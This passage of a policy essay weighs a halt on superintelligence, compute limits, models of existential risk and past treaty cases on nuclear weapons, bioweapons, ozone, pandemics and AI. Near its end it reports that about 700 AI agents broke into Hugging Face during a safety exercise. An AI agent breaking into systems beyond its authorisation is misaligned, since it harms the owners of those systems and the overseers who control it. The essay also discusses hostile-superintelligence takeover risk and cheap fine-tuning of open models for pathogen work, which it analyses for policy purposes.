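A halt on superintelligence might succeed where broader efforts at existential security fail, because it requires much less of institutions. Bostrom's Panopticon has to guard against every dangerous technology anyone might invent, while a halt prohibits only one. Governments would need to monitor a few chip factories, some thousands of data centers and a fairly small profession. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to progress.

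States may also have a selfish reason to comply. Suppose that two states value the present situation at 0, winning the race at 10, losing it at −10 and a catastrophe at −100, and that whichever AI comes first causes a catastrophe with probability *p*. If one state holds back, the other's expected value from racing is 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 10 − 110*p*, which is negative when *p* is above about 9%. A state that believed the risk was 10% would therefore keep to the halt even if it were certain to win.

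With the same figures, neither state has a reason to stop first. If the rival is racing, a state that holds back gets −10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, while a state that races with an even chance of winning gets −100*p*. Racing is better by 10(1 − *p*), whether the state's leaders are otherwise selfish or selfless. Self-interest can only sustain a halt that has already begun, which is why so much of the draft is about inspections. A state that put the risk at 1% would still gain by cheating, with an expected payoff of 8.9.

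Much therefore depends on what leaders believe. *Against Racing to AGI* argues that racing has much greater downsides for states, and possibly smaller benefits, than its supporters think. Yudkowsky and Soares say the main obstacle to stopping is that world leaders don't recognise the danger. Scher and colleagues admitted in 2025 that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt, and their July 2026 version still says that the political will does not exist. The agreements governments and companies have made since 2025 fall far short of a halt.

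Grace argues that restraint is more ordinary than people in AI tend to assume. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year. Almost no country pursues genetic modification of humans, though no explicit international agreement prevents it. These cases show that valuable technologies are not always inevitable. They are less reassuring about superintelligence, because governments might fear that it would let a rival dominate the world, and no government had that fear about a strep vaccine.

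### What a fixed compute limit permits

A limit on computation becomes weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after five years, a legal training run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 243 (3⁵) times as many operations with today's methods. That is 2.43 × 10²⁶ operations, about 80 times the number used to train DeepSeek-V3.

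Small clusters would also become a problem. Sixteen H100s can perform 10²² operations in about a week, so after five years an undeclared cluster of that size could match DeepSeek-V3's training in about nine days. To keep the original level of protection, governments would have to reduce the largest undeclared cluster by the same factor of 243, to less than a tenth of one H100, which a good gaming computer can match. They would then have to watch ordinary people's homes, and the halt would lose its main advantage over Bostrom's Panopticon.

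This is why the draft restricts research, though Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. If the restrictions slowed progress to a factor of 1.2 a year, the fixed limit would permit only about 2.5 times as much effective computation after five years, and small adjustments could offset that increase. Progress would probably slow somewhat anyway, since researchers could no longer test their ideas in very large training runs.

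But a ban on ideas is harder to enforce than a ban on data centres. Scher and colleagues estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI. Progress also comes in jumps. The "transformer" design behind today's language models is thought to have cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years' progress at the usual rate. If Byrnes is right that superintelligence mainly needs ideas, a few more inventions like this could make the limits ineffective before inspectors noticed.

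AI could do some of the forbidden research itself. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, they judged that existing models were not obviously good enough at research for this to matter much, so the draft concentrates on preventing new training. That assumption becomes less safe the longer governments wait, and supervising what every existing model does would be much more intrusive than restricting training.

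Someone would also have to keep tightening the limits. The head of the agreement's technical body could lower them immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it. Either country could refuse if it wanted looser limits.

### What would end the halt

Scher and colleagues expect a halt might need to last decades. They suggest lifting it once researchers have solved AI safety problems for several years in a row, experts agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence, governments can prevent misuse, and there is a single, globally monitored project to build one. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an earlier draft, similarly calls for the world to be confident that it can control such an AI and to have the necessary institutions in place.

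Experts might never agree. Dai observes that philosophers have fully solved almost none of their significant problems. If safety requires a settled theory of what is good, by his own standard the halt might never end. A purely technical test would be easier to pass, but it would not cover the moral mistakes that worry him most.

A halt could also end badly before anyone met the conditions. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders might suspect a secret project so strongly that they consider abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. If they did, they would be back in the race, possibly with better safety research than today.

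AI could speed up the safety research, as Forethought hopes, but Scher and colleagues think it would be irresponsible to rely on this. An early AI might not be clever enough to solve the problem, and a cleverer one might be too dangerous to trust with it.

Dai would rather use cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people of the very highest intelligence, and delay AI until they are old enough to work on it. Habryka says MIRI might also want a programme to enhance human intelligence after an international ban. Yudkowsky considered the idea in his 2008 paper on AI and global risk. He doubted that enhancing people would be easier or safer than building a friendly AI, but said he might switch jobs if it were.

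Byrnes doubts that cleverer people would help. Today's geniuses mostly don't work on AI safety, he says, and have done more to advance dangerous AI than friendly AI. If more geniuses sped up both kinds of work equally, humanity would reach the same disaster sooner. This objection is strongest if the race continues. During a halt that actually restricted dangerous research, the new geniuses would have fewer ways to do harm and more reason to work on safety.

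Even if parents began using the technology tomorrow, the first of these children would not start research for about 25 years. By then, if efficiency improved by a factor of only 1.2 a year, a fixed limit would permit about 95 times as much effective computation as it does now. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit for a generation to give the children time to grow up.

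## The case that lasting security is out of reach

Sceptics doubt that humanity will ever reach existential security, which people who want a protector, better institutions or a halt all hope for. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, states this doubt most precisely. He finds that nearly all the value of making a single century safer depends on risk falling steeply soon afterwards, and argues that nobody has given strong reasons to expect such a fall.

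### What one safer century is worth

Thorstad starts with a simple model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. It assumes that every century of human existence has the same value *v*, that every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction, and that nothing valuable happens after extinction. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − *r*, two centuries with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

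*v*[(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth 4*v*, because humanity survives four more centuries on average. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999*v*.

Suppose somebody reduces this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Surviving is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything after it, or *v*/*r* in total. Multiplying *fr* by *v*/*r* gives a gain of *fv*, which doesn't depend on the level of risk, because a higher risk leaves more to remove but reduces the value of surviving in proportion. For example, cutting a 20% risk to 18% adds 2 percentage points to the chance of getting 5*v*, which is worth 0.1*v*. Cutting a 2% risk to 1.8% adds 0.2 points to the chance of getting 50*v*, which is also worth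 0.1*v*.

Even eliminating this century's risk would gain only *v*, the value of a century of human life. That is a great deal, but far less than the vast future people have in mind when they call existential risk the overriding moral priority.

Future centuries may be better or more populous than this one, but that adds less to the value of cutting risk than one might expect. If the *n*th century from now is worth *n*² times as much as this one, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth gains 4.5*v*. If the risk is 0.2%, the same proportional cut gains almost 50,000*v*. A sudden jump in value would matter more. If humanity spread through space and every century after this one were worth a million times as much, cutting the risk from 20% to 18% would gain about 80,000*v*. But the jump in value would not make humanity's remaining time any longer.

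An AI protector would presumably reduce the risk in every century, not just this one. Suppose it cut the risk from 20% to 2% a century for as long as humanity lasted. The future would then be worth 49*v* instead of 4*v*. That gain would be well worth having, but humanity would still last only about 5,000 years on average, less than half the time since people began farming. To provide lasting security, a protector would have to prevent far more than nine in ten catastrophes.

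### If the danger is short

The picture changes if the present is a time of perils. Suppose that the risk is *r* for *N* centuries and then falls to a much lower level, *s*. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction *f* now gains

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *fr*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ × *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*.

The part before the plus sign is the benefit during the dangerous period, which is always less than *fv*. The rest is the extra chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of a safe future. If the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.01% a century afterwards, cutting this century's risk to 18% raises the chance of reaching safety from 64% to 65.6%. A safe future is worth 9,999*v*, so the extra 1.6 percentage points are worth about 160*v*, compared with 0.036*v* for the benefit during the two dangerous centuries.

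Thorstad calculates the gain from the same cut for other paths of risk, in multiples of *v*:

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

(His text attaches the figure of 160*v* to a later risk of 0.1%, but his table and formula both give 0.01%.)

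The gain is large only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces this danger for a weekend and should do a great deal to survive it. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die, so he would do better to enjoy the time he has. If humanity is more like the second person, it makes sense to help people alive now. In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, he argues for concentrating on present problems such as poverty, disease and the rise of authoritarianism.

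Even the risk in the bottom row of the table, 0.01% a century, is too high for existential security, because it would leave humanity only about a 37% chance of surviving a million years.

### Wisdom, wealth and other planets

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an earlier version of the paper, Thorstad (2022) called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false". The later version says only that the hypothesis is not well supported. This fits his arguments better, because he mainly attacks the reasons people give for believing it. He points out that pessimists blame today's high risk on powerful technology, and that future technology will probably be more powerful.

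Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wise enough to handle it. Ord thinks that humanity as a whole could acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that joining a united world would give a country with 5% of the world's people at most twenty times as many people to protect, so it could make reducing risk at most twenty times as important to that country. But the risk has to fall 2,000-fold to get from 20% to 0.01%. As for patience, some governments have appointed commissioners to speak for future generations, but voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they were.

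The calculation about unity is too pessimistic. A united world would care about more people, but it would also have no rival states to race or fight. If most of the danger came from arms races, ending them could reduce the risk by much more than a factor of twenty.

Thorstad thinks a better argument comes from economics. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, existential risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they move workers and research into safety. In a simple case, risk is proportional to consumption divided by safety output. If consumption grows by 2% a year and safety output by 4%, risk falls by about 1.9% a year, or 86% a century, which is fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving forever.

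Thorstad objects that pessimists mostly fear technology rather than consumption. In Aschenbrenner's model, moving workers from consumer goods to safety directly lowers the risk, but in reality people would still know how to build a virus. Safety research can itself be dangerous, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Finally, Aschenbrenner assumes that society divides its resources in the best possible way, which free-riding tends to prevent. A friendly AI that controlled the safety budget might overcome this last problem, but it would still face the other two.

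Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural existential risk over the next century at about 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for all existential risk. A hostile superintelligence that had conquered Earth would probably not spare a colony on Mars. Colonies around distant stars might have years of warning, but Thorstad thinks spreading that far would take many millennia. If existential risk stayed at 20% a century, humanity would have about a 1% chance of surviving even 2,000 years.

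These objections weaken the case for expecting risk to fall, but the view that it will stay high needs support too. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years, which would be practically impossible if every century had carried a 20% risk. Pessimists therefore already believe that the risk has risen sharply. Expecting it to stay at its new level forever also means forecasting the effects of technology that nobody has seen.

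### Whether AI could end the dangerous period

In a footnote to *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad sets aside the argument that AI could end the time of perils, for example through a singleton, saying that it raises too many questions for one paper. This leaves step 2 of the argument for friendly AI open. His other conclusions may help supporters of that argument, because if wisdom, wealth and space settlement will not end the danger soon, AI is the main candidate left.

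Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, doubts Good's prediction that AI will improve itself until it is far beyond human intelligence. In one of Bostrom's models, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such claims need exceptionally strong evidence, because rapid growth often levels off. A famous model from 1960 implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

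He also expects good ideas to become harder to find. From 1971 to 2014 the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by the end, maintaining that rate took 18 times as much research as at the start. Slow steps, such as building factories and power supplies, can also limit overall progress. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole process is only ten times faster. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance.

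Thorstad is right that a few years of rapid progress would not prove that progress will continue far beyond human ability. But his evidence comes mostly from research by people, whose numbers grow slowly. If AI does the research, improving AI also increases the amount of research done. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability takes twice as much research as the last. If each doubling also makes AI four times as productive at research, the next will take half as long. If each doubling instead takes four times as much research as the last and makes AI only twice as productive, the next will take twice as long. Thorstad replies that easy discoveries run out whoever makes them. That is true, but it doesn't tell us whether research will get harder faster than AI gets better at it.

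His argument most weakens the idea of a single protector, which needs a large lead over everyone else. AI that improved gradually could still help inspect data centres and detect pandemics. Slower progress would also make a sudden takeover by a hostile superintelligence less likely, so today's risk would be lower too.

Supporters of friendly AI can also reply that the danger from building superintelligence is a transition risk, which need not recur in every century. On Ord's estimates, removing the risk from AI would lower the total risk over the next century from 1 in 6 to about 7%, if the risks are independent. But at a constant 7% a century, humanity would still last only about thirteen more centuries on average. For lasting security, friendly AI would also have to reduce the other risks and keep new ones from replacing them.

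### Dangerous knowledge

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that superintelligence could create new dangers even if it did what its makers wanted. People will want AI to discover how nature works because that knowledge is extremely useful, but much of it will also be dangerous. Quantum mechanics helped produce semiconductors and modern molecular biology, but also nuclear weapons, and Nielsen thinks nobody could have had the benefits without the dangers. An AI that greatly accelerated science might find what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap to make and could kill nearly everyone.

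One candidate is mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Some scientists fear that immune systems would fail to recognise them and that they would spread unchecked. Researchers who had been working towards mirror life have publicly given it up, but a group that wanted a catastrophe would be much harder to persuade. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits, some of them with scientific training, and police found enough of the nerve gas sarin to kill over four million people. Its attacks killed only dozens, partly because the cult was incompetent, and Nielsen fears that AI could make such groups more capable.

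A friendly AI would presumably refuse to help such a group, but other AI systems might not. Armies and open-source developers would disagree with consumer companies about which knowledge is too dangerous to reveal. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars was enough to retrain an openly available model to be far more helpful for making pandemic agents. Nielsen thinks unrestricted systems will always be easier to build, because "understand the world as well as possible" is a clear goal, while restrictions depend on judgements that people dispute and revise. He adds that alignment research can hasten the danger by making AI easier to sell. For example, training with human feedback made ChatGPT more polite, and ChatGPT's success helped start a race among developers.

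Nielsen allows that lasting security might still be reached in two ways. One organisation with an aligned superintelligence might come to dominate everybody else, or people might develop forms of government that hardly exist today. The first is a protector, which brings a danger of tyranny, and the second is a more ambitious version of repairing institutions. His argument therefore shows that good goals in one system would not be enough while other people could build systems without them, but it doesn't show that friendly AI could never bring lasting security.

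How long the danger lasts would also depend on whether the dangerous discoveries run out. If twenty remain and each carries a one-off 2% risk of catastrophe, the total risk is about 33%, however quickly AI makes them, and it ends with the last discovery. But if each discovery instead leaves behind a risk of 0.01% a year, as a new weapon might, together they produce a risk of about 18% a century until somebody finds a way to remove it. A civilisation could therefore make every possible discovery and still be living in a time of perils.

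### Institutions that correct their own errors

Thorstad finds it hard to believe that institutions founded today to reduce existential risk will still exist, or have successors, in millions of years. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do any intellectual work people can) would make it technologically feasible to preserve detailed values perfectly, and to build institutions that competently pursued them for at least millions of years and plausibly trillions.

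A computer can store an institution's goals exactly, keep several copies and compare them regularly. Suppose each copy has an independent 1% chance of getting a particular digit wrong between checks. With three copies, a majority vote gives the wrong digit only if at least two are wrong, and the chance of that is about 0.03%. With five copies the chance is about 1 in 100,000, and with eleven it is less than 1 in 2 billion. After each vote, the computer repairs the faulty copies, so the next round starts with a perfect set. Storing the copies far apart would stop a single earthquake or fire from destroying them all.

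An institution must also act on its goals, and the meaning of a perfectly preserved text can still change. Today's neural networks don't keep their goals in a separate file that engineers could protect while the rest of the system learns. The institution might therefore have to store whole copies of the original AI, use them to check the decisions of later versions, and restore an old copy if a later one drifted. These copies would be much more stable than the changing staff of a human institution.

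Holden Karnofsky also argues in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* that a mostly digital society could remain stable for billions of years. But he counts this among the weakest parts of his wider argument about the importance of this century, and calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

Voting among copies corrects only errors that the copies do not share. If the founders gave the AI bad values, every copy would have them, and the system would undo any improvement in a single copy. The founders could let the AI revise its values as it learned, but then its original values would no longer be secure. A rule against any reasoning that might change those values would better protect them, but it would also stop moral progress.

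Physics imposes other limits. Two copies a hundred light years apart would need two hundred years to exchange a question and an answer, so copies spread across the galaxy could not check each other quickly. Every computer also needs energy, which will eventually run out. An alien civilisation with better technology might destroy all the copies, even if they had kept their goals faithfully. These limits still allow a future vastly longer than human history.

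Error correction can keep a protector's goals stable, but the protector could still fail if it met a danger it couldn't handle. A fire brigade could keep its founding purpose for ten thousand years and still lose a city to a fire it couldn't put out.

### What friendly AI would have to achieve

Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, lists 18 claims that may be needed to show that aligned AI would end the time of perils and open up an overwhelmingly valuable future. Many of them concern today's danger or the value of the future, such as whether digital minds would have good lives. Five bear directly on whether AI would lower the risk for good:

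- Aligned AI can deal with all the other existential risks.
- It also prevents the danger from misaligned AI.
- It stays aligned indefinitely.
- No bad actor ever controls an AI that simply does what its developers intend.
- No unforeseen danger destroys humanity.

AI could make people richer without making them much safer. Bernard notes that if technological progress has no limit, new threats may keep appearing, and even if it has a limit, some dangerous inventions may still be unknown. He also doubts that AI could prevent every natural disaster, and thinks wars between great powers might be even harder to prevent.

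If all 18 claims were necessary and independent, and each had a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be about 4 in a million. At 75% each, it would be 0.56%. Bernard warns against taking these figures literally, because the claims are related and some may be unnecessary. For the five claims about security alone, the chance that all are true is about 24% if each is 75% likely, and 59% if each is 90% likely. The claims probably tend to be true together, which would raise these figures. For example, an AI strong enough to prevent engineered pandemics would have a better chance of stopping a hostile AI. One supporter whom Bernard quotes puts the chance of reaching such a robust state above 50%.

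Even a small chance of lasting security can dominate a calculation of expected value. Suppose somebody gives a 1% chance to Thorstad's most favourable path, with two dangerous centuries and a risk of 0.01% a century afterwards, and a 99% chance to a constant risk of 20%. Cutting this century's risk to 18% then gains 1.7*v* on average, and 94% of that gain comes from the favourable path. Bernard points out that people who reason like this must be comfortable with basing their decisions on small probabilities. The same reasoning gives less support to building a superintelligence, because a 1% chance of lasting security is a reason to make this century safer, and the attempt to build a superintelligence might make this century more dangerous.

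## How institutions have handled catastrophic risks so far

The reasons for distrusting unaided institutions come mostly from theory, which predicts failure even in some cases where governments have succeeded. For example, the ozone layer is a global public good, yet every country has joined the treaty that protects it. Governments have done much worse with biological weapons. Comparing such cases gives a better idea of when distrust is justified.

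### Nuclear weapons

The United States and the Soviet Union probably came closest to nuclear war in October 1962, after American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. On 27 October, American ships dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and Vasili Arkhipov, another officer on board, talked him out of it. The crisis ended when the Soviet Union agreed to remove its missiles and the United States secretly agreed to remove some of its own from Turkey.

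The American and Soviet governments learned from the Cuban Missile Crisis. Within a year they had set up a direct communications link and, with Britain, banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. But they kept building nuclear weapons, and the world had about twice as many by 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had to decide whether a warning of American missiles was real.

Governments have had some success in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that the countries without nuclear weapons are not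 diverting uranium or plutonium to make them. South Africa built six bombs, took them apart and joined the treaty in 1991.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Iraq, a member, ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The treaty also commits the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament, but it sets no deadline and nobody inspects their progress.

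Even so, the world's arsenals have shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, including retired ones awaiting dismantling. *Три в уме*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, cites Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures of 4,400 usable warheads in Russia, 3,700 in the United States and 620 in China. France has about 290 and Britain about 225. Treaties weren't the only cause of the cuts, since the end of the Cold War removed much of the reason for having so many weapons.

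In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord describes how the superpowers found a way to prove that they were giving up bombers. They sawed the aircraft in half and pulled the halves apart, so that the other side could see the damage from the air. Ord complains that many people who think nobody could verify an agreement on AI have spent less than a day on the problem.

New START, which took effect in 2011, was the last treaty to limit the two largest nuclear arsenals. It allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, and 700 deployed missiles and bombers to carry them. Each side could inspect the other up to 18 times a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, and the treaty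 expired in February 2026.

President Trump had turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep to the main limits while they worked out a replacement, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial from a group that campaigns for arms control. The Trump administration wanted a new agreement to include China, and by December no negotiations had begun.

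Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They agreed to discuss reducing nuclear risks and repeated a formula from 1985, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals. The five recognised nuclear powers had endorsed the same formula in January 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine. The United States then broke off strategic stability talks with Russia. China held one arms control meeting with the United States in November 2023 and declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. Governments have therefore tended to stop discussing nuclear danger when worsening relations were increasing it.

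Less ambitious arrangements have lasted longer. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* notes that the United States and Russia still carry out a range of Cold War risk-reduction measures. They have agreed to notify each other of missile launches, and each runs a communications centre around the clock. On 11 September 2001, the United States used its centre to assure the Kremlin that the American military alert was not aimed at Russia. Such measures are easier to keep because neither country has to give up any weapons.

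### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. Nearly every country has joined, but the convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention from the start, although it was one of the treaty's three official custodians. Soon after signing, it greatly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed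 bad meat, and the truth was not officially admitted until 1992, when the Soviet Union had collapsed and Russia had a new government.

The American record is better, but the United States gave up less by showing restraint. President Nixon ended the country's biological weapons programme in 1969, before the convention existed, partly because his advisers thought such weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal.

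Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent much of the 1990s negotiating a system of inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, saying that inspectors would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. This objection has some force, because the same tanks can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon. Inspections of data centres could expose secrets in the same way. A new working group began in 2022, but by the end of 2025 it had not agreed on how to verify compliance with the ban.

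The Biological Weapons Convention's support unit has about four staff. Ord pointed out in *The Precipice* that its budget was smaller than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. Any large member could easily afford a hundred inspectors, so cost alone cannot explain why the convention has none. A more likely reason is that some governments don't want inspectors in their own laboratories.

### Smallpox and the ozone layer

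The Soviet government also helped eradicate smallpox, one of the diseases it was turning into a weapon. In 1958 it proposed a worldwide campaign to the World Health Organization (WHO), and later donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. An American, Donald Henderson, led the main effort from 1967, when the disease was still killing about 2 million people a year. Health workers searched for outbreaks, isolated the patients and vaccinated the people around them. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Independent commissions then checked country by country before WHO declared in 1980 that smallpox was gone. The campaign cost about $300 million.

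Smallpox was an unusually good target for eradication. It infected only humans, nearly every patient had an obvious rash, and one vaccination protected people for years. Each country benefited from getting rid of its own cases, and no government could gain an advantage over a rival by letting the disease spread at home. Rich countries could also stop vaccinating their people once the disease had disappeared everywhere.

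Protecting the ozone layer meant replacing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first required members only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, but later amendments phased them out completely. Poorer countries got extra time to comply and money to convert their factories.

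The countries in the Montreal Protocol have phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals that the treaty controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world, and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

The Montreal Protocol dealt with free-riding by restricting trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed out. A few companies made most of the CFCs, which also helped. The largest, DuPont, had cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it when regulation seemed likely again. The cheap substitutes that made the treaty work were therefore available partly because a treaty was expected.

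Cheating is also hard to hide, because anyone with the right instruments can measure the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. Biopreparat's work was easier to hide, because nobody outside the Soviet Union could measure what was growing in its tanks.

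### Scientists' restraint on mirror life

Scientists sometimes hold back from dangerous research without a treaty. In December 2024, 38 of them argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe. Some had worked towards mirror life themselves, including the biologist Kate Adamala, who gave up the work. They thought such bacteria were still at least a decade away.

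The scientists discussed the danger before anyone acted, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend to counter the unilateralist's curse. Ord points out in his interview with Wiblin that nobody inspects the world's laboratories for human cloning either, and he thinks scientists don't clone people because they no longer want to.

But giving up mirror life required little sacrifice. Few scientists had built careers on it, nobody was selling it, and as far as anyone knows no army wanted it. The restraint has also been tested for only two years, on a technology that nobody can make yet. It does show that scientists can act on a danger before it has hurt anyone, which institutions must do to prevent extinction.

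### Pandemics

COVID-19 tested the International Health Regulations, which had required governments since 2007 to report dangerous outbreaks promptly. On 30 January 2020 WHO declared an international emergency, its highest level of alarm at the time, but many governments did little for another month. When vaccines arrived, rich countries bought most of the early supply. COVAX, a scheme to share vaccines worldwide, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 and delivered about half that. WHO estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021.

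Scientists and companies did much better than diplomats, producing effective vaccines in under a year. Governments helped by placing large orders before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Each country wanted vaccines for its own people, so this part of the response didn't depend on generosity.

WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left one of its hardest parts to an annex. The annex would require countries to share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens quickly, and would give them access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. A poor country has little reason to share a new virus freely if rich countries will then buy all the vaccine. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that negotiators held eight meetings from July 2025 without finishing, made progress at a ninth in November 2026,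 and planned three more for early 2027. They now aim to finish by May 2027, as WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirms.

Until they do, countries can't ratify the agreement, according to Deutschlandfunk's *WHO-Chef Tedros fordert Ratifizierung von Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026), which reported on the talks during an Ebola epidemic in the Congo. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that delegates in September were still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover and which laboratories should take part. Some saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. Their caution is defensible for a legal text that may last decades, but the next pandemic could start before they finish. The governments also had about as strong a motive to act as institutions ever get, because they had just lived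 through a disaster that harmed all of them.

### Agreements on AI

Governments began meeting about the dangers of advanced AI in November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to set their own limits on acceptable risk, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks within those limits.

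The summits then moved away from safety. Britain had called its meeting the AI Safety Summit, but France called the one in Paris in February 2025 the AI Action Summit. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration. India held an AI Impact Summit a year later. Outside the summits, Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to verify compliance. In September 2026 six American technology companies signed an accord with Trump at the White House that promised internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

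The United States and China have since agreed to talk regularly. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts of a deal made during Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. They would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange by November, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. (The American text says "super intelligence", which is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.)

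Recent accidents gave the United States and China a reason to plan a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise. If agents like these broke into a Chinese hospital's computers by accident, China might think the United States had attacked it. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist whom VOA interviewed, says each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on.

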